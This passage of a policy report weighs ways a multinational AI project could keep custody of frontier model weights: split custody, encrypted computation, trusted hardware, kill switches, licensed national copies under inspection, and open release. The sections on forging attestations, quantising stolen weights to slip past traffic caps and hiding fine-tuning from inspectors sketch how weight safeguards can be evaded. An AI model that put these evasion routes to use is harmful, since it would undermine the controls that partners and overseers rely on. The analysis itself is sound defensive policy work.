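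Other researchers have removed layers to make models cheaper to run, then tried to restore the lost performance. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from models with two to eight billion weights and fine-tuned them on the complete model's answers. The best results kept about 90 per cent of the original scores on multiple-choice tests, but usually less than 65 per cent on tasks such as writing code or solving problems step by step. Training specifically on school mathematics raised a Llama model with layers removed from 0.9 per cent correct to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the original.

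*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models of under two billion weights. After losing an eighth to a quarter of their blocks, the models kept at most 7 per cent of their original scores in mathematics and in calling software tools. Fine-tuning on only a million tokens restored tool use to 54 to 97 per cent of its original level, but mathematics to only 15 to 38 per cent. With about four and a half times as many tokens, mathematics reached 29 to 58 per cent.

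These experiments probably overstate how well a missing piece would protect a model against a state. The researchers left the gap empty and made most of their repairs with a single chip, whereas a state could fill the gap with new layers and use many more chips. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible. Mathematical ability was slow to recover, however, which is some comfort to the partners because a state that stole most of a model would presumably want it for difficult work.

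Long and colleagues instead made the pieces go out of date. Suppose one layer multiplies its result by 5 and the next divides by 5. The model gives the same answers, but neither altered layer works with an old version of the other. Their system does this repeatedly with random matrices at every boundary between participants, much like refreshing the shares of a secret. If a spy copied one site's layers in March and another's in June, the two sets would not fit together. Making the change every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to the time the model took to answer and 10 per cent to its memory use. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched layers took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train it from scratch.

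The tests ran on one machine with models of about a billion weights, and the method assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker holds only a few pieces at a time. Nine founding states do not fit those assumptions well. Several of them could pool their current pieces, which fit together, and under the two-thirds rule only five would be needed to assemble nearly all the weights. The method also makes the complete weights hard to inspect, as Long and colleagues point out. A joint project might need to inspect them to check whether its model is safe.

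### Calculating on shares

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Suppose the three people in the earlier example, who hold 10, 2 and 5 as shares of the secret weight 7, want to multiply the weight by 2. Each doubles their own share, which gives 9, 4 and 10 modulo 11. Any two of these new shares are enough to recover the right answer, 3 (14 modulo 11), and nobody has to reconstruct the original weight.

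Adding shares is just as easy. Multiplying two shared secrets is harder because it produces a more complicated curve, and the parties have to exchange messages to simplify it. A language model has to multiply secrets a great many times if the user's question is secret as well as the weights. It also uses functions that are awkward to build from additions and multiplications.

Running a model on split weights is far too slow for daily use. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for AI services, reports that the first test on a model of seven billion weights took about five minutes per token. At that speed a 1,000-token answer would take three and a half days, and a frontier model can be hundreds of times larger. Later systems are faster, but the review still puts the delay at orders of magnitude above normal. Most tests have used models about the size of BERT, a language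 model from 2018 with a few hundred million weights at most. *FuseFSS* (2026), a system for two servers, cut the time for the larger version of BERT by about a quarter compared with the best earlier system of its type. Many more improvements of that size would be needed to make the method practical for daily use.

Adding parties slows the computation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four raised the time to run one small network from 0.47 to 1.81 seconds, not counting any delay between sites. The project could use three servers to do the work for nine founders, but then the operators of those three could combine their shares.

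Many of these systems also assume that the parties follow the rules while trying to learn what they can. That assumption suits competing hospitals better than rival states. Some versions can protect against a party that sends false messages, but this requires extra computation. No version protects against a group of colluding founders large enough to recover the secret.

### Calculating on encrypted data

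With homomorphic encryption, one machine can do the whole calculation on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without ever having the key. Martic and colleagues note that the founders could share the key among themselves. The host would then run a model it could not read.

In 2018 Martic and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at more than 1,000 times for each multiplication, and that of multi-party computation at more than 24 times. They ruled out both for training large networks. Homomorphic encryption has since improved a great deal. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used it to run Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on a 128-token question in 43 seconds with eight Nvidia B200 chips. One B200 takes 0.02 seconds without encryption, so the encrypted version took about 2,000 times as long on eight times as many chips. On eight older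 A100 chips, *Cerium* took 111 seconds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 41 seconds by encoding the model's calculations differently, and took 21.6 seconds on its fastest machine.

All these times cover reading the question and producing the first token of the answer. Jayashankar and colleagues leave efficient generation of the remaining tokens to future work.

A more basic problem for custody is that both systems encrypt the user's question but leave the weights unencrypted on the server, with no protection from the host. They were built for a hospital that doesn't want to show patient records to an AI company. A partner in a joint facility might want the same privacy, but the operator would then be unable to check for misuse.

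Encrypting the weights as well would require more computation, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. Memory may be the worse obstacle. In the form the calculation requires, Llama-3-8B's weights filled 112 terabytes until Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to about one terabyte. Their compression exploits repeated patterns in the unencrypted weights, and good encryption would hide those patterns. Homomorphic encryption of the weights is therefore not a realistic option in 2026 for a model with a trillion weights.

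### Hardware that hides the weights from its operator

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that is meant to keep data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. The chip encrypts what it stores in memory and decrypts it only inside the protected area. It can also use a key that the manufacturer built into it to sign an attestation, a statement of which program it is running.

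This works well with a shared key. Each founder would check the attestation and send its share only if the machine was running the agreed program. Once six shares arrived, the protected area would rebuild the key, decrypt the weights and start answering questions. The host would supply electricity and cooling but could not see the machine's contents.

Large models also run at close to their normal speed in the protected mode of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tested attestation on models of seven to nine billion weights. Fingerprinting the model took about a minute and was done only once, and the hardware attestation then added 0.07 to 0.13 per cent overhead. *SecureInfer* (2025) keeps only the most sensitive parts of a model in protected hardware and runs the rest on ordinary graphics chips at almost full speed. However,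 *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a flaw in one such partial design that could expose all the weights.

The hardware is weakest against whoever houses it. In 2025 academic researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to observe the traffic between the processor and its memory, and from this recover keys that the protection depends on. With the right keys, an attacker can forge an attestation, and the founders would then send their shares to an unprotected machine that looked protected. Chip makers generally say that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a bank renting space from a cloud company, but a host state could take a machine apart in a government laboratory.

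The United States would have a further advantage, because Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American. A government that could order Anthropic to suspend its models within hours might also order a chip maker to sign a false attestation. The other founders could ask for chips with keys they had installed jointly, but they would still have to trust the chips' design.

The other founders could make physical attacks harder by sealing the machines in cases that erase the machines' keys when opened, and by keeping their own guards and cameras at the site. The host would then have to evade or expel the guards, which the other founders would notice. That is better than an arrangement that lets the host copy the weights in secret.

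### What the shut-off switches could add

MacAskill's kill switches would be most useful at this point. Protected machines can keep the decrypted weights in temporary memory only, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off. If the host expelled the guards, a switch that erased the keys and cut the power would leave the host with an encrypted file it could not unlock without five other founders. A switch that only stopped the chips would be less effective, because the weights might still be in them.

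MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept switches controlled by other countries. His footnote offers a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. No single leader could then shut down the whole project. But if Germany's chips were in Texas, its signal to destroy them might not get through once the Americans had decided to take them. If the chips were in Germany, it could be sure of destroying them, but the American chips would keep working.

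Destroying chips would limit how many copies of the model the host could run and how quickly it could train a successor, though it would leave a stolen copy intact. This might be enough to deter a seizure if the host needed the allies' chips to stay ahead.

If the host had already secretly broken into one protected machine, the switches would come too late. The allies might reasonably conclude that they would be safer with their own working copy of the weights.

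## Giving each partner a licensed copy under inspection

Under Belfield's alternative to central access, the project would securely send a copy of the weights to a licensed holder in each member state, either a company or a public agency. The holder could fine-tune the model for particular uses and offer access to it within its own country. Most users would still reach the model through an interface, but a domestic body would run it. An International AI Agency, which Belfield proposes in the same paper, could oversee the project, the transfers and the holders.

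The project could also pass on its chips. After training a model and moving to the next generation of hardware, it could sell or transfer the old chips to the licensed holders. This would recover some of the cost, and inspectors would know which chips each holder had received. It would also give each partner everything it needed to keep running the model without anyone's permission.

### What partners would gain

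With licensed copies, no single holder could cut off the others' access. If the United States ordered a joint facility to stop serving foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026, a licensed holder in Germany could keep serving German hospitals and ministries. The German holder could also keep operating if the central facility lost power or someone cut an undersea cable.

Partners could also keep their questions private from the host state. But the central operator would lose the logs that help it spot misuse, so inspectors would have to read each partner's logs or work without logs.

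A holder could also adapt the model to national needs, for example by training it on local medical guidelines. In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says the company already licenses its weights so that customers' technical teams can modify them at will.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that restricting fine-tuning could particularly hurt people whose languages a model handles poorly. But they suggest letting users fine-tune through an interface, with access that the operator can later withdraw. The user would send in training data, and the operator would train the model and keep the resulting file. A partner that wants to adapt a model therefore needs its own copy only if its data is too sensitive to send abroad, as patient records or military reports might be.

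Belfield also mentions speed, which is a weaker argument. Light in optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to travel the 11,000 kilometres between Washington and Tokyo, so a question and its answer spend at least 110 milliseconds in transit. Someone who waits several seconds for an answer will hardly notice the delay. An AI agent that made 1,000 requests one after another would lose nearly two minutes, and the delay would matter more to a robot that had to react immediately.

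### How far the uranium comparison holds

Belfield compares a jointly run AI facility to a uranium enrichment plant, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors the fuel that the plant ships. He notes that President Eisenhower originally suggested an international bank that would take custody of nuclear material. Governments instead created the IAEA, which mostly inspects material that states hold themselves, an arrangement closer to licensed holding than to central custody.

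Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on bookkeeping. For each site they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A fuel factory that starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 50 and ships 48 should have 102 left. If inspectors measure 101.5, half a tonne is unaccounted for, and they ask whether measurement error could explain it.

Power stations are easier to check because the fuel arrives in large assemblies with serial numbers, each holding roughly half a tonne of uranium. Inspectors can count the assemblies and use seals and cameras between visits. For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sets the amount that could contribute to a bomb at 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Fuel that is 4.5 per cent uranium-235 contains that amount in about 1.7 tonnes of uranium, or three to four assemblies.

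The same formula is useless for weights. If a licensed holder starts the year with one copy, receives none, ships none and has one left, the formula shows nothing missing, even if an employee made another copy every night.

A stolen model is also much closer to being usable than stolen reactor fuel. Low-enriched uranium will not work in a bomb, so the thief would have to enrich it much further, typically to about 90 per cent, in a plant that inspectors might find. Running model weights takes only suitable chips and code, which a licensed holder already has.

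Reactor fuel also runs out. A power station typically needs a new batch every year or two, so the supplier keeps some influence over the station. Weights do not wear out, although a model may fall behind newer ones. The project could create a similar dependence by sending encrypted weights to protected machines, with a key that expired after a year. If the project refused to renew the key, the partner would have up to a year to prepare.

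A lease that expires would give the central facility back some of the power that partners wanted to escape. The partners would presumably ask for a long lease, while those most worried about misuse would prefer a short one. A state that extracted the weights from the protected machines could ignore the expiry date.

Belfield points out that inspectors must watch for diversion of plutonium as well as uranium. Plutonium forms inside the fuel while a reactor runs. A licensed model's answers could similarly be diverted to train a second model outside the licence, and inspectors who guarded only the original file would miss this.

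### What inspectors could check

An inspector could confirm that the holder's declared machines had the approved weights, usually by calculating a cryptographic hash of the weights file on site and comparing it with the project's record. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long, calculated from a file of any size. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash.

A holder allowed to fine-tune the model would have to register each new version, and inspectors could test it for dangerous capabilities before approving it. Inspectors would also need trustworthy equipment to check which version was answering users, because the holder could otherwise show them an approved file while running a different one.

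For data centres more generally, Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not reply in time, it may be doing undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating. This could reveal a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

Fine-tuning can be much quicker. Training a trillion-weight model on ten million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Sixty-four chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would finish in about 40 minutes. Inspectors might easily mistake that for a busy period of ordinary use, so they would need detailed records of what the chips were doing. Whether the project could limit fine-tuning by building resistance into the model is a separate technical question.

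Inspectors could also measure how much data left the site. A 1,000-token answer is about four kilobytes of text, so a million such answers a day come to four gigabytes. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take 250 days, even if the site stopped serving users. Inspectors could cap outgoing traffic and investigate sudden increases. They would also have to control drives and the people carrying them, since an employee could take the weights out on a portable drive without using the network.

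These checks would work better against a dishonest employee than against the partner's government. A government could order a domestic company to hand over the weights secretly. It could also delay inspectors at the gate or replace the guards. Resident inspectors would make these actions harder to hide, but partners might resist having foreigners permanently inside a building used by their defence ministry.

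The project could put a different watermark in each copy by making small changes to the weights that barely affect the model's answers. If a copy appeared on the internet, investigators could work out which holder had received it. That might make staff more careful and discourage a holder from leaking the model on purpose. A watermark would not help if a state kept a stolen copy in a secret laboratory, because investigators would have no file to examine.

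Inspecting the declared machines could not rule out a copy elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors can take swabs and sometimes find particles from undeclared work years after it happened. Copying a file may leave a log entry, but a government that controls the machine may be able to delete it. Inspectors could still look for undeclared chips or investigate a sudden improvement in a state's AI systems. Neither would be conclusive, and if a state stored a copy without running it, inspectors would have almost nothing to find.

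### The chance that one of nine copies leaks

Suppose the nine founders in Forethought's plan each held a licensed copy. At the same illustrative risk as before, an independent 3 per cent a year for each copy, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be

1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 24 per cent

Over five years it would be 1 − 0.97⁴⁵, or about 75 per cent. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

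| Assumed yearly risk | At least one leak in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at 3% | 3% | 14% |
| Nine independent copies at 3% each | 24% | 75% |
| Nine copies at 3% each, which all leak together or not at all | 3% | 14% |
| Nine independent copies at 3% each, plus a 5% chance of a shared flaw that exposes them all | 28% | 80% |
| Nine independent copies at 0.5% each | 4% | 20% |
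| Eight independent copies at 0.5% and one at 10% | 14% | 52% |

Shared weaknesses can raise or lower the result. If every site's 3 per cent risk came entirely from the same flaw, nine copies would be no more likely to produce a leak than one, because all nine sites would fail together. A more realistic concern is that a common flaw, such as a fault in the same security software, would add to the separate risks of bribed staff and careless managers.

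Better security reduces the risk a great deal, but every site needs it. In the last row, one poorly protected holder accounts for most of the risk. To keep the five-year risk of any leak below 5 per cent, each of nine equally protected sites would need a yearly risk of about one in 900. The project could move towards the 5 per cent target by licensing fewer holders or by withholding each copy until the site passes a demanding inspection. A partner that had paid for the model but failed the inspection would be unhappy with either policy.

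### Two leaks from approved recipients

In February 2023, Meta tried a loose version of licensed access by offering the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. A download link for the model soon appeared on the message board 4chan, as CyberScoop reported, and copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down. In a June letter to Meta on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that the leak came within days of the announcement and was predictable.

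The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to prevent wider distribution. They also asked whether it had considered offering access through an interface or a restricted environment that it ran. Meta could have stopped a researcher's access under either arrangement, but once the file was on BitTorrent, it could only ask people to stop sharing it.

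Mistral lost control of a model in a similar way. Around 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-weight model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Mensch then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 because it wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

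The leaked copy was watermarked. It was also quantised, which means its weights were stored less precisely to save space. At four bits per weight, a model of this size takes up 35 gigabytes, compared with 140 at sixteen bits. A thief at a licensed site could also quantise the model, which would make it somewhat worse but get it past a traffic limit much sooner. Another user soon produced an unquantised version of Miqu, though converting a file back does not restore the lost precision.

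Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify the source. He did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model, but left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider giving attribution. The files were still online when VentureBeat published its report. Mistral called the model old, so the company may have had little reason to pursue the matter.

Both leaks show that a developer can choose who receives its weights and still lose control of them through one person. We can't infer from them how often a well-guarded national site would leak. Meta was sharing a research model, not protecting a state secret, and Mistral distributed its model "quite openly" by Mensch's account. Many other customers may have received weights without leaking them. However, both leaks became known because someone published the files, so this record would not include a recipient that quietly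 passed a model to an intelligence service.

### American export rules for weights

A joint facility in the United States would also need the American government's permission to send the weights abroad. In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to create general rules for such transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. Officials would consider the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

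The requirement applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The trillion-weight model in the earlier example, trained on ten trillion tokens, would have fallen below this threshold, at 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A joint project that wanted to control every capable model would need a test based on both what the model could do and how much computing was used to train it.

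The bureau saw some risk of theft even when an approved recipient was in an allied country with strong export controls. But it also thought American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it allowed storage abroad under strict security conditions. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, also describes an exception for organisations headquartered in certain allied and partner countries. Those countries included all eight American allies in Forethought's plan.

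The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also contained a warning for cloud companies that helped certain foreign customers train powerful models. It described a substantial risk that the weights would be passed on "due to their digital nature". The same problem makes Belfield's licensed holders hard to inspect.

Companies never had to comply with the licensing requirement because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected to the burden on companies and to treating dozens of countries as second-tier partners. Members of a joint project could make a similar complaint if only some of them qualified for a licensed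 copy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally repealed the special export category for model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. The new restrictions concern chips, particularly those in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They also require a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

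Singapore is one of the five. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested it as neutral ground for their consortium, but an international body that bought advanced American chips for a facility there would now need the US government's approval. The United States could therefore influence the project even without hosting the site or holding the weights.

The government can also control a particular model. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic required a licence for any export or re-export of Mythos and Fable, and for any transfer of them within a foreign country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If a licensed holder in Japan had possessed either model, a similar order could have restricted the holder from passing the weights to another Japanese organisation.

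The June letter raised the unresolved legal question of whether a company exports a model when a foreigner merely uses it. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review discusses it. Sending the file is much more clearly an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau has long treated sending software abroad, or making it available for download there, as an export. The bureau traditionally did not treat remote use as an export if the user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

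A facility in the United States that sent out licensed copies would be more exposed to export controls than one that offered only an interface. The founding agreement could commit the American government to approve deliveries, but a later government might still block further ones. It would have much less power over a copy that had already arrived. It could punish the partner or withhold chips, but the partner could keep using the model in the meantime.

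American AI companies generally avoid this position by keeping closed weights under their own control. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how the leading laboratories have traditionally run models on their own servers and sold access. They also offer models through cloud companies, some of whose data centres are in Europe and Asia, where customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. Now that the special category for weights is gone, the terms for storing them abroad depend mainly on private contracts between developers and cloud companies, along with general export law and any order aimed at a particular model.

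Such a site may be close to its users and comply with local privacy law, but it does not give the host country a licensed copy in Belfield's sense. Weights in a local data centre would not have protected a European ministry from Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June unless a European body had controlled the machines and the keys.

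## Publishing the weights or sharing them freely

Central access, split custody and licensed copies all require the partners to keep the weights from someone for years. If the project published the weights, guards and inspectors would have only unreleased models to protect from the day of release. The project would post a hash with the weights so that anyone could check that their copy was genuine.

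### What a defector would still gain

Suppose a model is worth 10 points a year to any state that can use it, and 5 more if its rivals can't. Under central access, a host that locks out its partners goes from 10 to 15, while each partner falls from 10 to 0. If the weights are public, every state gets 10. The host can't take away a partner's 10 or get the extra 5, so it gains nothing by seizing the facility. A partner also gains nothing by smuggling out a copy, because it could have downloaded one.

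This is a strong argument among states that distrust one another, because it doesn't depend on inspectors, tamper-proof chips or anyone's good behaviour. An honest state also doesn't have to prove that it has no secret copy, since every state is allowed to have a copy.

Supporters of openness also want to spread power more widely. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* objects that existing European programmes mostly help companies enter the market. It calls on the European Union to support a family of open-source foundation models (general-purpose models on which developers build applications) and put the use of these models under democratic control.

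A state could still gain by getting the model early. A partner that stole a late checkpoint three months before release would have a three-month lead. The project would therefore have to guard the weights during training and testing, though for months instead of years.

Partners with the same weights may also differ in how much they can use them. The United States could run some fifteen times as many copies of a published model as the European Union, because it has that much more AI computing capacity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. Publication would stop the host from withholding the weights, but a partner with few chips would still depend on someone else's data centre.

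### Project Tapestry trains a shared model across countries

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is trying to build a model that its participants can share in this way. Its *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a common base model from which each partner can make a "sovereign derivative", a version it owns and controls. The partners are universities, companies and research programmes, though the project invites governments to join.

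Yann LeCun, the coalition's chief science adviser, argues that open weights alone don't let people take part in making a model. He says that most of the world downloads the finished model while almost no one helps shape it. Tapestry would let participants download the model and help shape it. Each site would train the shared model on its own data and send back the changed weights, while its most sensitive data stayed where it was.

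In the simplest version of this method, two sites start with identical copies of the model. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and, after some training, is 0.56 at one site and 0.52 at the other. The sites exchange their weights, take the average, 0.54, and continue from there. They do this for every weight in the model. If they wait too long between merges, the copies drift apart, and their average may be worse than either.

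On 1 September 2026 the AI Alliance announced its first result: four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. BharatGen, an Indian public research programme, and Monash University in Australia took part. The next stage is to go "from two nodes to many", which suggests the consortium training ran between only two sites at a time.

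Halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training constant made the result about a third worse. Frequent merging is a problem for large models, though, because each merge requires sending all the weights. Over the ten-gigabit connection in the earlier example, the transfers for a hundred merges of a one-terabyte model would take 22 hours if training paused for them.

Unequal equipment also limited how much the sites gained from each other's updates. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. A joint project between rich and poor states would face much larger differences. More encouragingly, when one site dropped out, the other carried on from the latest update it had received.

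The finding least favourable to the project was that further training on culturally grounded material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. A government that made a national derivative to reflect its country's values might therefore get a model that gave the desired answers on a questionnaire but otherwise behaved much as before.

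The AI Alliance's project page gives no model sizes for these tests, so it is hard to judge whether infrequent merging would carry the same penalty for a frontier model. The coalition plans to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026. It would attempt a frontier-scale model no earlier than summer 2027, if it has enough computing power, data and money.

### Partners may leave with the model

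Every site that trains the base model in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* needs a working copy of it, so these participants have all the layers throughout. No participant ever had all the layers of the divided model that Martic and colleagues tested. Tapestry's technical site lists a "right to exit" among the things that countries and companies need. Taking the weights and leaving, the defection that split custody is meant to prevent, is a normal part of membership in Tapestry.

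Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic, one of the organisations involved, calls the principle "anti-capture". In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), which covers a meeting of about 30 people in Paris in May, he explains it as "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you". He wants the architecture to guarantee this, so that participants need not rely on a contract.

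The guarantee covers only the model a participant already has. Updates come from everywhere, but a central group reviews and combines them and can later undo individual changes. Whoever controls that group decides whose improvements enter the shared model. An excluded participant could continue from its last copy, but only with its own chips and without the others' data.

It is also unclear how open the base model will be to outsiders. The AI Alliance calls it a "shared open foundation model", but lists access to improved base models among the benefits of contributing data, which would be little incentive if anyone could download them. The project plans to start with an existing open model and later use base models that the consortium owns. If it shared those only with members, each member would have a copy that could leak, as with licensed holders, but the project would not have Belfield's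 inspectors.

Exchanging weights doesn't fully protect private data. The changes training makes to a model's weights can reveal something about the training examples, and a Tapestry working group is studying this leakage. A defence ministry would want to know how much the weights could reveal before it trained a shared model on its own records.

### European states pool computing power

States are pooling resources in the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's statement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. They are combining public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory.

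Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory is a non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion. The larger figure may include the value of public computing time. Telecompaper expects the laboratory to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

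Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives the computing contribution as 100 million chip-hours a year. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles and no person checks them before publication, so the figure may be wrong. If it is right, EFAI would have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year, a little over twice what the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would need.

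EFAI could therefore train a large model, but the run would use more than 40 per cent of a year's computing time. Its private funding averages €160 million a year, far less than the $1 billion that a frontier training run might cost, although this excludes the public computing time. EFAI seems more likely to run many smaller experiments. Le Fil IA reports that the laboratory will study new kinds of AI architecture, such as models of the physical world. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) says that Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, is on EFAI's advisory committee.

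Le Fil IA calls EFAI an open laboratory. That could mean it will publish its weights, or only that it will publish papers and work with outside researchers. EFAI's non-profit status doesn't settle this either, because a non-profit can own a model and license it to whomever it likes.

Under the plans that seem to have led to EFAI, companies might end up with some of the results. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described a non-profit laboratory that would do research too early for the market and then let new companies spin out of it. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), discussed the same plan and supported handing projects over once private capital could take charge, but warned that several contributors would need to manage intellectual property carefully. If a spin-out took a model with it and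 closed the weights, the seven states could end up buying access to a model they had helped to make.

CFG also expected the laboratory to do security-sensitive work and attract spies, which is hard to reconcile with full openness. The founders might publish most models and keep a few secret, but they would still need a custody agreement for the secret ones.

OpenEuroLLM has a clearer commitment to openness. It is a group of 20 European companies, research institutions and computing centres with a budget of €37.4 million, according to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*. In *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, the group promises to share the tools, recipes and intermediate results of training. A country that received these as well as the weights would be better able to build a successor. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) similarly argues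 that technical sovereignty depends on skilled teams, joint development and governance as well as licence terms.

The Commission has also chosen the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that the model will have more than 400 billion parameters. At 400 billion, it would be about a seventh the size of Kimi K3, which anyone can already download.

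### Independence is a different aim from restraint

These projects aim to gain independence or do better research. Telecompaper describes EFAI as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers. Its seven founding states all belong to the European Union, and they are not pooling their chips out of fear of what another member might do with a secret model. Their willingness to cooperate is therefore weak evidence of whether the United States and China would accept open release from a joint facility.

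The drawback of publication, for a project meant to restrain AI development, is that it gives the model to every state that refused to join, as well as to companies and criminals. A government outside the agreement would get the same weights as the founders without paying for them, admitting inspectors or limiting its own training. The project would also lose the reward that Ho and colleagues hoped to offer states for joining a wider system of AI governance.

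Partners who publish the weights also give up the controls that come with central custody, and users may be able to remove safeguards trained into the model. The partners' main remaining control would be over what they train. They could leave dangerous material out of the training data, stop at a less capable model, or not train one at all.

That is still a form of restraint if the partners can prevent rival training runs elsewhere. But it relies heavily on their judgement before release, because they can't recall the model if they misjudge what it can do.

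A government that mainly fears falling behind would welcome a public model, because its rivals could not use that model to pull ahead. But a government that fears what anyone could do with the model would prefer almost any other form of custody.

Tapestry's method could also make restraint harder. If developers learned to train frontier models by occasionally exchanging weights between ordinary-looking sites, inspectors could no longer rely on finding large clusters of chips. Tapestry has not shown that this works at frontier scale, and merging less often carries a penalty, which is somewhat reassuring, but success would solve a technical problem that Belfield hoped would stay difficult.

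### Does closing the weights only move the risk?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, rejects the view that governments must choose between dangerous openness and safe restriction. If they restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes argues, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies and developers outside Western rules. The authorities would see less of what people were doing with AI, and the danger might be no smaller.

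The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that employees ignore bans, but not that closed weights drove them to do so, since many of the best-known public tools are themselves closed models. Gomes also points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, but those buyers were evading controls on chips, not on a particular model.

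Withholding a model shifts risk elsewhere only if users also have a comparable model available elsewhere. If a joint facility withheld a model no better than Kimi K3, a government that was refused the weights could download Kimi K3 instead, and the facility would have achieved little. If the facility's model were far ahead of anything public, the government would have no equivalent, so the displacement argument is weakest for the models that partners would worry about most.

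Gomes's argument about displacement does not always favour publication. Gomes thinks that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where auditors could see it, although some determined users would still go elsewhere. This arrangement resembles a joint facility that keeps one copy and gives its partners generous access, so someone could accept the whole argument and still prefer central custody.

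Gomes prefers wide distribution of weights combined with controls in the chips. The chips would produce signed records of training runs and limit computing power for work without such a record. Trusted execution environments would protect sensitive calculations. An international body with a role similar to the IAEA's would oversee the system. Gomes also proposes safety tests before release and legal liability for companies that deploy modified models.

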